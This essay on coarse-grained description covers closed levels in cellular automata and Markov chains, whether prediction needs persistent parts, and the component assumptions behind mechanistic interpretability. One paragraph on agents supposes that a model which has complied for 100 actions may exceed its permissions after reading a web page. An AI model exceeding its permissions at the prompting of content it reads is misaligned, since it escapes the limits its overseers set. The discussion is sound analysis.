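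Rule 184 has a more useful coarser description. The rule is a simple model of single-lane traffic, in which each 1 is a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in pairs and record only how many cars each pair contains. The resulting three-state automaton predicts where the road will be empty, where traffic will flow freely and where it will jam. A traffic planner might well want to predict jams without tracking individual cars.

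Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that a summary can discard. Irrelevant detail does not affect the system's later states. Under rule 128, for example, a single 1 surrounded by 0s disappears after one step, so ignoring it makes no difference in the long run. Relevant detail changes the later states but not their summaries. Under rule 146, replacing one mixed group with another can change the detailed rows over an ever wider region, but every summary stays the same.

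A summary that discards only irrelevant detail can still describe everything the system does in the long run, but it is just as complex as the original. For rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 states of a 12-cell group without losing anything relevant. The remaining description still supports universal computation, so we would still have to run it step by step. The large simplification from rule 146 to rule 128 was possible only because it discards relevant detail. Whether that is acceptable depends on what we want to know. In a random starting row, one group in eight is 111. After three steps, one in 512 is, and after six, one in 32,768. The summary is soon 0 almost everywhere, while the underlying cells still look random. It is useful mainly for predicting how long a large block of 1s will last.

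These results weaken the inference from irreducibility to unpredictability but do not eliminate it. An irreducible system can have predictable aspects, but they may not be the ones we care about.

### Closed levels in systems with chance

For Markov chains, the corresponding property is lumpability. A chain is strongly lumpable if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to any given other group. The grouped process is then also a Markov chain, whatever the starting probabilities. In a weakly lumpable chain, this is true for at least one choice of starting probabilities.

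The four-state chain with two weakly linked parts does not meet the condition exactly, because only one state in each part leads to the other part. If every state had the same 0.3 chance of crossing, a two-state model would be exact, even though the parts would interact strongly. A closed level requires only that the details inside a group make no difference to what the group does next, so weak coupling is not necessary. Weak coupling meets this requirement approximately, by giving each part time to settle, whereas symmetry can meet it exactly and immediately.

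Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. With 100 molecules there are about 10^30 possible arrangements, but the number of molecules in the left chamber can take only 101 values. If that number is 60, it falls by one with probability 0.6q and rises by one with probability 0.4q, whichever 60 molecules they are. Knowing the count therefore lets us predict later counts as well as knowing which chamber each molecule is in. Choosing which molecules to place on the left, beyond how many, also gives no extra control over later counts.

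This depends on the molecules being interchangeable. Suppose half of them were heavy and moved only half as readily. The count would fall with probability 0.35q if the 60 on the left included 50 heavy ones, but 0.55q if they included only 10. The total would no longer be enough, although a separate count for each kind would restore a closed level. Three kinds of molecule would require three counts, and if every molecule were different we would need the full list. Lillicrap and Kording's objection to comparing brains with gases, that each cell may be unique, amounts to saying that brains are closer to this last case.

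Rosas and colleagues extend the idea to processes with longer memories than a Markov chain. They compare two ways of sorting the past, which they call machines. The ε-machine (epsilon) of a macro level groups macro histories that lead to the same forecast of the macro future. The υ-machine (upsilon) instead groups micro histories that lead to the same forecast of the macro future. If the υ-machine separates micro histories that look the same in the macro data, some micro detail matters to the forecast. For the gas, both machines sort histories by the present count alone.

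From these machines they define three kinds of closure:

- A macro level has informational closure if it is closed in the sense already defined, so that the micro past adds no information about its future.
- It has causal closure if the two machines match, so that each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other.
- It has computational closure if its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the ε-machine of the micro level, so that knowing the state of the detailed machine is enough to know the state of the coarse one.

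Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. But both machines are built from forecasts, so causal closure does not always guarantee the results of interventions. Rosas and colleagues say it does so only if we observe the whole system, or if intervening leaves the system's transition probabilities unchanged.

They also prove that a level with either property has computational closure, provided its variables depend only on the present micro state. The reverse is not true, as a chain with four states shows. From states 1 and 3 the chain moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Suppose we record A for states 1 and 2 and B for states 3 and 4, and all four states are equally likely at the start. The record then looks like a series of fair coin tosses, so past letters don't help predict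 the next one. But the present state determines the next letter, because 1 and 3 always lead to A and 2 and 4 always lead to B. The coarse level has computational closure only because its ε-machine has a single state, which is trivially a coarse-graining of anything.

Informational closure can also be trivial. If part of a system is pure noise, neither its past nor anything else helps predict its future, so it counts as closed. Under rule 60, each cell becomes the parity of itself and one neighbour, so every cell is counted twice in the total, which is always even. The row's parity is therefore also closed, being perfectly predictable, but it carries no information, whereas under rule 150 it preserves one bit about the start. Rosas and colleagues identify such cases by the size of the ε-machine, which has one state when there is nothing to compute. By this test, the reduction of rule 110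 to rule 0 would be trivial, but the test doesn't establish whether anyone would find a level with a larger machine interesting.

Even a useful closed level may reveal little about the parts underneath it. McKenzie (2025) warns in *Emergence* that a theory can agree with experiment even when its objects and interactions are quite different from the real ones. For example, models that treat water molecules as rigid bodies with point charges can reproduce the conditions under which water freezes or boils. If many different micro levels would produce the same macro behaviour, we can't work out which one is real just by predicting that behaviour correctly.

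Finding closed levels is a separate problem. Trying every grouping soon becomes impractical, because there are 52 ways to group five states and 115,975 ways to group ten. Rosas and colleagues point to existing algorithms for finding lumpable groupings, which one could apply to the states of the ε-machine, but they acknowledge that estimating this machine from data is difficult for large systems.

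### The argument against interpretability

Wolfram applies his ideas to neural networks in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024). He argues that training searches through a vast range of complicated computations until it finds one that "just happens to achieve the right results", rather than building structured mechanisms. He expects trained networks to contain limited pockets of reducibility, where some regularity makes a simpler description possible, but he does not expect a general explanation of what the networks do. If he is right, interpretability researchers will have isolated successes but will never understand a whole network.

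Wolfram's evidence comes from very small models. In one, a program repeatedly makes a random change to the table of a three-colour cellular automaton and discards changes that take it further from the goal of a pattern that survives for exactly 40 steps and then dies out. Different runs reach the goal with very different rules, and Wolfram sees no clear procedure in any of them. In another model, each position in an array can follow either rule 4 or rule 146, and random changes to these choices produce a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. This is his most telling example, because he can construct a simple, understandable solution by placing a single rule 146 cell in the right position, but the random search has no tendency to find it and normally produces something more complicated.

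The examples differ from real networks in ways that could matter. Training adjusts weights by calculating which small changes will reduce the error, not by trying random changes. Survival for exactly 40 steps is an arbitrary goal, whereas a network that predicts text may do better if it learns regularities in language, and these could leave recognisable structure inside it. Neither difference proves that trained networks are easier to understand, so we have to study them to find out.

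A bigger weakness is that Wolfram judges these systems largely by their appearance. Rule 146 also looks random, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found its closed level only by searching for one. Wolfram reports a coarse regularity in a related model. He trained an array of cells to compute a simple function, then gave it every possible input, including kinds not used in training. The most common result was an empty row, and the next most common were the two correct values of the function.

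The results for cellular automata don't carry over to neural networks either. The proof for rule 146 assumes that every cell follows the same rule. If the middle of three cells instead follows rule 4, under which only 010 produces a 1, then 00100 turns into 111 and the proof fails. Wolfram's mixed arrays can contain this combination. Israeli and Goldenfeld's broader argument assumes that a few table entries generate the whole system, and they limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. A large network has billions of weights, which training adjusts separately. It may still have coarser descriptions, but we cannot infer this from the survey of the 256 rules.

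Some neural networks have closed levels. In a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, every neuron is either on or off and receives signals from all the others. The designer calculates the weights from the patterns the network should remember. Rosas and colleagues show that the overlaps between the present state and the stored patterns are enough to predict the future overlaps. A network of 1,000 neurons with five stored patterns has 2^1000 states, but five numbers describe its progress towards a memory. Each overlap, like a feature, is a measurement along a direction in the space of activations. Every neuron contributes to all five overlaps, so the closed level does not correspond to any division of the neurons into groups. This level exists because of the formula for the weights. Ordinary training imposes no such formula, so researchers would have to test whether the features in one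 layer of a trained network are enough to predict those in the next. Causal abstraction applies a similar condition to interventions.

Wolfram's original claim about computational irreducibility concerns processes that run for a very long time. A forward pass, the computation that takes a network from one input to one output, has a fixed number of stages. A transformer with 100 layers uses all 100 for each token, whether the question is easy or hard. We can find out what the network will do with a particular input by running it, so the lack of a shortcut is not much of an obstacle.

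This reply has limits. A short computation can still be hard to describe. Wolfram's small arrays run for only a few dozen steps, yet he says they have no simple explanation. Researchers also want to know how a network will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, so we cannot run them all. This difficulty comes from the number of inputs, so it can arise even in very shallow systems. For example, no known method always determines quickly whether some input makes a logical formula true, even when the formula has only two layers of operations. But that concerns the hardest formulas, and the questions we ask about a particular network may be easier.

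Text generation brings back long iteration, because a language model adds each new token to its input before it produces the next. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes. Suppose that a model is writing out successive rows of rule 110 without making mistakes. Irreducibility clearly applies here, so understanding the model's weights would not let us skip to the thousandth row without computing the earlier ones. But it would let us replace billions of arithmetic operations per token with a table of eight entries. We could also predict that the model will go on producing rows of 0s and 1s without calculating any of them.

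Agents are harder to predict. An agent is a model that acts repeatedly on its surroundings, for example by running programs or opening web pages, and uses the results to choose its next action. No description of the network alone can be closed, because much of the network's future input comes from outside. Small differences can also grow, as they did when one model gave 80 different answers to the same request. A useful coarse variable would have to be insensitive to such differences. One candidate might be whether an agent has stayed within its permissions, but a record of past compliance would not show in advance when the agent will exceed them. An agent that has complied for 100 actions may still exceed its permissions on the next because of a web page it has just read.

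## Whether prediction needs persistent boundaries between parts

The later parity of a ring of cells can be predicted from its current parity, even though no smaller group of cells determines the ring's parity. Someone could still argue that such cases are exceptions and that prediction normally depends on lasting parts. Prediction requires a regularity that recurs. A regularity relates variables, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, and to use it again we must be able to identify the same variables. On this view, since a variable is always a property of something, we need parts whose boundaries last from one occasion to the next.

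Scientific practice gives this some support. McKenzie thinks a key insight in relating a whole system to its smallest components is to find an intermediate scale at which new entities appear and interact only weakly. The first three steps of the argument also seem right, but the last is doubtful because we may be able to identify a variable again without finding the same part again.

### Gases, gliders, flames and accidents

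Prediction doesn't always need persistent boundaries between parts. If we heat a gas in a sealed rigid container so that its absolute temperature rises by 10%, its pressure also rises by 10%, even though the molecules have no lasting neighbours and no region of the gas keeps its contents. The prediction fails if the container leaks, but the container's wall encloses the whole gas instead of dividing it into parts. Even an outer wall isn't always necessary. In the open air, we can replace amount and volume with density, which the gas law still relates to temperature and pressure. A weather station can measure temperature and pressure at one place while the wind keeps replacing the air, because we identify these variables by where and how to measure them.

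The Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears after four steps one cell further along a diagonal. It then shares only one cell with the original pattern, and after eight steps it shares none. We can still predict that after 400 steps the glider will have moved 100 cells along the diagonal.

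A defender of the argument could reasonably count the border of dead cells that moves with the glider as its boundary, but then a part can last without consisting of the same things. The prediction also assumes that the glider doesn't run into another pattern. In the Game of Life we can rule this out in advance, because influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so nothing more than 400 cells from the glider's final position can interfere in 400 steps. We have no such guarantee for most real systems. Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, argues that machines and organisms necessarily interact strongly with their surroundings, so we can treat them as closed only as long as nothing unusual happens outside.

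A candle flame is a harder case for anyone who thinks prediction needs persistent boundaries. Gas passes through it in a fraction of a second, and it has no definite edge, because its brightness, temperature and composition all change gradually. Yet flames are predictable in some respects. For example, the length of a small, steady gas flame is roughly proportional to the flow of fuel. Someone who measures to the tip of the bright region will get a different length from someone who measures to the hottest point, but each can make predictions by sticking to one definition, without claiming that the flame really ends there.

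In the fourth case, the parts last but their arrangement does not. The French critic Roland Barthes died in 1980 after a laundry truck hit him on his way home from a lunch with François Mitterrand. Glennan (2009), in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, calls the process that killed him an ephemeral mechanism. By his definition, such a mechanism is a collection of interacting parts that satisfies three conditions:

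- General relations describe how a change in one part changes another.
- The parts may have come together by chance or through outside factors.
- Their arrangement is short-lived and is not an instance of a type that occurs repeatedly.

In Glennan's example, Barthes and the truck met only once, but the effect of a heavy vehicle on a human body is well known. That knowledge also helps to identify the truck's momentum and solidity, rather than the name painted on its side, as contributing to the death. Glennan says we describe the collision in terms of the truck instead of its bumper partly because the truck's properties are generally stable unless something intervenes, and the bumper accelerates with the rest of the truck. An ephemeral mechanism therefore needs parts that last long enough to interact, but its organisation doesn't have to last.

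It also separates explanation from prediction. Nobody could have predicted the accident from a general theory of literary critics and trucks, because it depended on exact times and places, but it is easy to explain once we know them. Glennan adds that how ephemeral an event looks can depend on how finely we describe it. For example, the war that began on a particular date in 1914 may have required the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, but some war between the great powers may have been likely anyway, given their alliances and the arms race.

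### Predicting a network's loss

We can predict the loss of a neural network without identifying any of its internal parts. The loss is the average error that training reduces, usually measured on examples not used for training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes *neural scaling laws*, in which the final loss of networks with similar designs follows a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. For example, if the loss is proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the number of weights, each tenfold increase in N reduces the remaining loss by about 21%. We can fit such a curve to small networks and use it to estimate the loss of a larger one before training it.

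Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Candidate explanations include the structure of the data and the superposition of features, and the network's design and training method may also matter. The law also doesn't predict which questions a network will answer correctly, because many different patterns of success and failure can produce the same average. Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale statistics of networks follow no simple law, or don't seem to until someone finds the right quantity to plot them against.

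Researchers partly understand another of these laws. The *sharpness* of a network's loss is its greatest curvature at the present weights. If training uses all the examples at every step, the sharpness typically rises and then levels off near 2/η, where η (eta) is the step size. This value can be derived from the loss ½hx², which has a single weight x and curvature h. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηh. When h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x overshoots the minimum by more each time. With a step size of 0.01, for example, the limit is 200, and a curvature of 250 gives a factor of −1.5. In a real network, the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which reduces the sharpness. This explains the levelling off without dividing the network into components, but the earlier rise still has no quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

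### Relations that survive changes

If lasting parts don't make a regularity useful, something else must distinguish useful regularities from coincidences. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) proposes *invariance*. A relation is invariant if it continues to hold when we change the variables in it, and the range of changes over which it holds is its domain of invariance. The gas law is invariant because it still gives the correct pressure when we heat or compress the gas. An invariant relation doesn't have to hold under every change, and some relations are more invariant than others.

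Woodward calls the relevant changes *interventions*. An intervention on X with respect to Y is a process that changes X and affects Y, if at all, only through X. It must also be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. In a drug trial, assigning a patient to the treatment group is not an intervention in this sense if learning of the assignment itself speeds the patient's recovery.

His best example is a barometer. When atmospheric pressure falls, the barometer falls and a storm often follows. If we instead choose readings at random and nail the dial in place at each one, the readings no longer help us predict storms. The relation between readings and storms is reliable enough for forecasting, but it is not invariant under interventions on the barometer.

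Woodward points out that any generalisation, however accidental, survives some changes in background conditions, so surviving such changes does not show that a generalisation is more than accidental. For example, it may have been true in January 1999 that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket were dimes. This would have remained true if Mars had been somewhere else or the air pressure in Paris had been different, but putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned it into a dime.

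On his account, we explain an outcome by showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different. From the gas law, we can work out what the pressure would have been at another temperature. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, but the pills don't explain why a particular man isn't pregnant, since stopping them would make no difference. By this standard, a scaling law has some explanatory value, because researchers can vary the size of a network and the law correctly describes how its loss would change. But the law doesn't help someone who wants to change one particular thing that a trained network does.

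Like the argument for lasting parts, Woodward's account requires something to persist, because an intervention has to change the value of a variable for the same individual. He doubts that we can make sense of changing a raven into a trout, for example, so "species" would not be a suitable variable for that bird. But the individual can be the whole system. A gas survives being heated, for instance, and this doesn't require any boundaries inside it.

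### Causes that cannot be changed separately

Some philosophers, including Woodward, tie causation to *modularity*. Roughly, a system is modular if we can change each effect in it independently of the others. If every causal system had to be modular, every one would contain separately adjustable parts, although they might be hard to find.

Cartwright (2001) argues in *Modularity* that many ordinary systems are not modular. In her toaster example, a lever moves the rack and also breaks an electrical circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so in a working toaster nothing can move the rack alone. We could remove the bolt, but Cartwright thinks the bolt is part of the reason the toaster follows the causal laws it does, and that it is a mistake to treat it as one more cause inside the system. She also imagines a bomb sealed so well that nobody can affect one stage of its mechanism without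 affecting all of them. If causation required modularity, either such a bomb would be impossible or its stages would not cause one another.

Cartwright's *Causation* gives the more practical example of a carburettor, in which the shape of the chamber influences the airflow, the air pressure and the amount of petrol that the air draws in. An engineer who widens the narrow passage to let more air through will probably also reduce the pressure drop that sucks petrol out of the nozzle. A separate mechanism for each of these relations would waste space and material, so a good designer makes one shape serve several purposes. Because the relations depend on the same shape, we can't change one of the carburettor's causal laws and leave the rest alone, but we can still understand the carburettor and predict what it does.

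One reply is that people need not be able to carry out the interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines X as a direct cause of Y if changing X would change Y while separate interventions held all the other variables fixed, and a natural process can count as an intervention. This reply handles the sealed bomb fairly well, because it doesn't matter that nobody can reach the mechanism. It works less well for the toaster. To find out whether the lever breaks the circuit directly or by moving the rack, we would have to hold the rack still while the lever moved. Anything that did so would break the connection between them, and the toaster would no longer be the system we were asking about.

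The philosopher Daniel Hausman instead replies that every factor has so many causes that any two factors probably have some they don't share, and that we could use these to change one factor without the other. Cartwright finds this plausible for single events outside any organised system, but not for systems whose repeatable behaviour depends on one underlying structure. The dispute continued over a related principle, the causal Markov condition, which holds that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) acknowledge that Cartwright's comments exposed gaps in their argument for the condition, and they reconstruct that argument. Cartwright (2006) responds in *From metaphysics to method* that their proof is invalid.

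Cartwright accepts modularity where it exists, and she says that in a modular system it makes sense to ask what changing one cause would do. Whether a particular system is modular is an empirical question, and we can treat it as one without settling what causation is in general.

### What a boundary adds

A boundary lets us ignore whatever is behind it. The statistical version of this idea is the *Markov blanket*, a term introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables such that, once we know their values, we can learn nothing more about it from any other variable.

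Suppose that X is the result of a fair coin toss. B copies X with probability 0.9 and otherwise shows the opposite, and Y copies B in the same way. Y matches X if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. X is therefore a good guide to Y. Now suppose we know that B is heads. In 1,000 runs we expect this 500 times:

| When B is heads | Expected runs | Y is heads | Share |
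|---|---|---|---|
| X is heads | 450 | 405 | 90% |
| X is tails | 50 | 45 | 90% |

Once B is known, X adds no information about Y, so B is a Markov blanket of Y. Someone who observes B can predict Y as well as these variables allow without observing X. Prediction was possible without the blanket, but it was less accurate.

Knowing that B is a Markov blanket is not enough to predict what would happen if we intervened. Suppose B is the atmospheric pressure, high or low with equal probability, X is a barometer, and Y is the weather. If the barometer and the weather each agree with the pressure 90% of the time, every probability is the same as in the chain of copies, so B is again a blanket and X again matches Y 82% of the time. In the chain, turning the coin over before B copies it would change the probabilities for Y, but moving the barometer's dial would not affect the weather. We cannot distinguish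 the two cases by passively observing these three variables, however many observations we make. A Markov blanket describes only the information that variables give about each other, so it is not the kind of boundary we need for acting on a part, which concerns influence.

### Blankets in models and in the world

The neuroscientist Karl Friston bases his free energy principle, a theory about things that persist, on Markov blankets. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he argues that any system that remains distinct from its surroundings has a blanket, a statistical boundary made up of sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the system, and active states, through which the system affects the surroundings. The surface of a cell is an example.

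*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) argues that the term "Markov blanket" combines two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a property of a model and shows which variables the modeller can ignore. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its environment. The paper accepts the mathematics of the first, but argues that it doesn't establish the second without further philosophical assumptions.

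The coin example shows why the choice of model matters. Suppose we can't observe B, only a record of it that is right 90% of the time. If the record is heads, Y is heads with probability 0.89 when X is heads and 0.50 when X is tails. X is informative about Y again, so the record is not a blanket. The physical process is the same, and only our choice of variables has changed.

Friston and his co-workers have two main answers. First, they define blankets using the equations that describe how a physical system changes, so the modeller can't draw them just anywhere. Second, in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston deny that the principle confuses a model with the world, and present it as a theory about how to model systems that themselves track their surroundings. This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a modelling tool, but it makes the principle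 harder to use as evidence that a particular boundary exists, since we would first have to show that the model contains the right variables.

Another problem is that a physical boundary doesn't guarantee a statistical one in a system that changes over time. Suppose that Y copies B, and then B copies X again. B's new value is no longer the one that influenced Y. Y still matches X 82% of the time whatever B's new value is, while that value alone predicts Y correctly only about 76% of the time. B's present state is therefore not a blanket, even though all of X's influence on Y passed through B. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) studied simple linear systems with weak coupling and found that the required blankets occurred only in a narrow range of cases.

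### Natural abstractions

Blankets depend on the variables we choose, but John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, conjectures that some choices are better than others for everyone. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most physical systems have a short summary that contains all the information about them that is relevant far away, and many kinds of minds would arrive at roughly the same summaries.

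A latent variable is one that we infer instead of observing directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a latent as natural if the observed variables are independent of one another once we know it, and if we can still work it out after leaving out any one of them. The temperature of a well-stirred tank with many thermometers in it comes close to meeting both conditions. The thermometers' errors are independent once we know the temperature, and we can estimate the temperature well without any particular thermometer.

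The main result has a short proof in a simple case. Suppose we can work out a latent L exactly from X alone, and also from Y alone. Let M be any other variable that makes X and Y independent once we know its value. For a given value of M, the value of L we get from X is then independent of the value we get from Y, yet the two are always equal. This is possible only if L does not vary, so M determines L. Therefore, if two people make the same predictions about X and Y, and each uses a latent that can be worked out from either variable and makes the two independent, each latent determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately.

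The temperature of the tank persists even though no wall divides the water. It is easy to identify again because many places carry information about it. In the coin example, B meets only the first condition, because X alone identifies B just 90% of the time.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) criticised an earlier version of the theory because its main theorems concerned infinitely large systems and did not establish that people or AI systems would converge on the same abstractions. Wentworth has acknowledged that finite systems were harder than he had expected. The later theorems cover finite systems, but apply only if a natural latent exists.

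Another objection is that whether information is redundant depends on which variables we choose. Suppose that two thermometers read 20.1 and 20.3 degrees. We can estimate the temperature from either reading. We could instead record their mean, 20.2, and their difference, 0.2, without losing any information. But if the thermometers have similar independent errors, only the mean carries information about the temperature, so we can no longer estimate it from either variable alone. Wentworth answers that physical influences are local, which favours variables that describe small regions. Critics reply that physicists often describe a group of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, and the centre of mass depends on all the particles. Locality probably narrows the choice, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one set of variables.

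### What prediction, explanation and intervention require

Prediction requires a repeatable way to measure some variables and a relation between them that holds under the conditions in which we use it. It does not generally require lasting parts. We can predict how a flame will behave even if its edge is vague, and a network's loss even if that loss belongs to no particular part. But the relation may fail when conditions change. A barometer forecasts storms only as long as nobody tampers with it, so predicting what will happen under changed conditions requires a relation that still holds after those changes.

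On Woodward's account, explanation requires invariance. It requires parts only if the explanation is mechanistic, and those parts need to last only as long as the episode we are explaining. Barthes and the truck that hit him lasted long enough for us to explain the collision, even if the arrangement that brought them together never occurs again.

Of the three aims, only acting on one part always requires a boundary, and the boundary has to survive the intervention. We also need a way to reach the part without changing the others, which the carburettor lacks. How long the boundary has to last depends on the purpose. A surgeon clamping an artery needs its walls to hold during one operation. A company developing a drug for millions of people needs the drug's target to be present, and to do much the same job, in every patient.

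## What mechanistic interpretability assumes about components

Like the surgeon and the drug company, interpretability researchers need different amounts of stability for different purposes, but they often use the same words for all of them. For example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. Someone who says that this network has a stable curve detector could mean any of seven things:

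- *Division*: the network's computation divides into parts, and one of them detects curves.
- *Sparse use*: only a few parts matter for any one image, so we can ignore the curve detector when explaining how the network handles a picture without curves.
- *Reuse*: the detector plays the same role for a bowl as for a car wheel.
- *Reproducibility*: if we repeat the analysis of the same network, we find the same detector.
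- *Persistence*: the detector keeps its role when developers train the network further.
- *Universality*: other networks contain a curve detector too.
- *Continuity*: future AI systems will have parts of the same kind, so today's methods will still find them.

Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. Olah and colleagues tested the curve detectors on artificial images of curves and found that each responded only near its expected angle. When they rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle took over. They also found that circle detectors in later layers draw on the curve detectors, and they wrote weights by hand that behaved much like the original ones. These results support division and reuse. They call their evidence for universality anecdotal, because they had seen curve detectors in several other image networks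 but hadn't compared them systematically. Their experiments don't address persistence or continuity.

Reproducibility is hardly an issue for individual neurons, since anyone who looks up the same neuron in the same network finds the same thing. But some methods have to learn their units. A *sparse autoencoder*, for example, is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and training it again may produce a different dictionary.

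### Reuse without reproducibility

Suppose a programmer writes the weights of a small network by hand. One layer stores a ship's heading as two activations, which measure how far it points north and how far it points east. One later part of the network uses both activations to compute the heading after a left turn, and another uses both to compute whether the ship is sailing into the wind. The programmer knows the two tasks share these activations because she designed the network that way.

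A researcher who hasn't seen the design now looks for two perpendicular directions from which he can reconstruct the activations exactly. Any perpendicular pair will do, so the random starting point of his method determines which pair he gets. The first run gives north and east, and the second gives north-east and south-east. He compares directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. No direction from one run has a cosine above 0.71 with any direction from the other, so none of them match if he requires a cosine of at least 0.9.

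Reproducibility has failed completely, but the network hasn't changed and both tasks still use the same two activations. Reproducibility is a property of the analysis, so its failure doesn't refute the claim that the network reuses components. It does mean that the researcher can no longer present "north-east" as a unit that belongs to the network. In this case he was looking for the wrong kind of unit: both runs found the same plane, and the network reuses that plane.

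An analysis can also be reproducible without finding anything that the network reuses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a worthless way to divide up a network's weights. For each example in the data, we make up a component that produces the network's output on that example and count it as irrelevant to all the others. We then add one more component so that the total equals the real weights. A million examples give a million and one components, which together reproduce every output in the data. If we make them up by a fixed recipe, we get the same components every time. Each example uses only one component, which is as sparse as possible, but no component is used twice and none helps with a new example.

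Sparse autoencoders can also end up with one dictionary entry per data point. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this happens if we keep making the dictionary larger and sparser. Showing that components are both sparsely used and reproducible therefore doesn't establish that they are reused.

### How researchers state the assumption

Olah and colleagues speculated that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. They modelled these three claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. They thought a strong claim could be worth stating even if it might be false. Later authors have been less tentative. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* defines features as the fundamental units of representation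 and calls circuits computational primitives.

The change is greatest for universality. Olah and colleagues wrote that circuits research could continue without it, but researchers would have to focus on a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls universality a fundamental premise, without which efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed. The earlier view seems right. If every network had its own procedures, we would have to analyse each one from scratch. That would take a lot of work, but the work would grow only in proportion to the number of networks.

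Universality would save a lot of work. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a possible periodic table of circuits that software could consult automatically when someone interprets a new model. How useful such a table would be depends on what networks share. In the experiments in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), small networks trained on the same mathematical tasks all used one family of circuits but learned different representations. Someone who knew the family would know what to look for in a new network, but would still have to examine it to find which representations it had learned.

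Sharkey and colleagues report broad agreement that how to decompose networks correctly remains a central problem, and they say nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature. They also describe the field as driven by the hypothesis that networks generalise by sharing computation between inputs. That hypothesis is probably the best general reason to expect reuse. A network that correctly handles a sentence it has never processed can't have memorised the answer, so it must be using something that also works for other sentences. But the shared part could be the whole network. For example, the ring of cells described earlier applies the same rule to every starting row, yet its parity doesn't belong to any smaller group of cells.

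Bushnaq and colleagues split a network's weights into *parameter components*, vectors that add up to the weights and are each meant to carry one mechanism. They say they "take for granted" that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same extent. Otherwise, they say, the network would not be modular and nobody could decompose it into separable functional units. By "modular" they mean that distinct parts do different things on different inputs. Cartwright and Woodward disagree about a different kind of modularity, which requires that we can change one causal relation without changing the rest.

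They have some evidence for the assumption. For a given input, a weight has no effect if it reads from a direction with no activation or feeds a neuron whose output is zero. But the assumption is about mechanisms, not individual weights and neurons. They acknowledge in a footnote that one would first have to accept that mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

Their inference also goes too far, because parts that are always used together can still be distinct. Every wheel of a running watch turns all the time, and a watchmaker can still take the watch apart and describe each wheel. A network that always multiplied its input by 3 and then added 1 would carry out two distinct steps on every input. Their method requires sparse use because it separates components by finding inputs on which one of them can be removed without harm, so it gives no reason to separate two parts that are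 always needed together.

### What each method needs

Interpretability methods rely on different assumptions about components. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a chosen concept, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. In *circuit discovery*, researchers choose a task and a set of candidate parts, such as attention heads or the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, then replace each part's activations to find which parts the task depends on. In *causal abstraction*, they compare a network with a simple algorithm and test whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

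| Method | What it looks for | What it needs | What a stronger conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A direction that tracks a chosen concept | The direction keeps tracking the concept wherever we apply the probe | To say that the network uses the concept: evidence from interventions |
| Sparse autoencoder | A dictionary of directions that rebuilds the activations | Division of the activations, sparse use, reuse | To call the directions the network's own units: reproducibility |
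| Circuit discovery | The parts that carry out one task | Division into the candidate parts, sparse use, reuse within the task | To explain other tasks: reuse across tasks |
| Causal abstraction | A match between an algorithm and places in the network | Division at those places, reuse across the tested inputs | To call it the network's real algorithm: no rival fits equally well |
| Parameter decomposition | Vectors that add up to the weights | Division of the weights, sparse use, reuse | To merge accounts of single inputs into one: components that don't interfere |

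Researchers can use any of these methods to analyse one fixed network without assuming persistence, universality or continuity. They need those assumptions when they apply a result to a later version of the network or to a different network.

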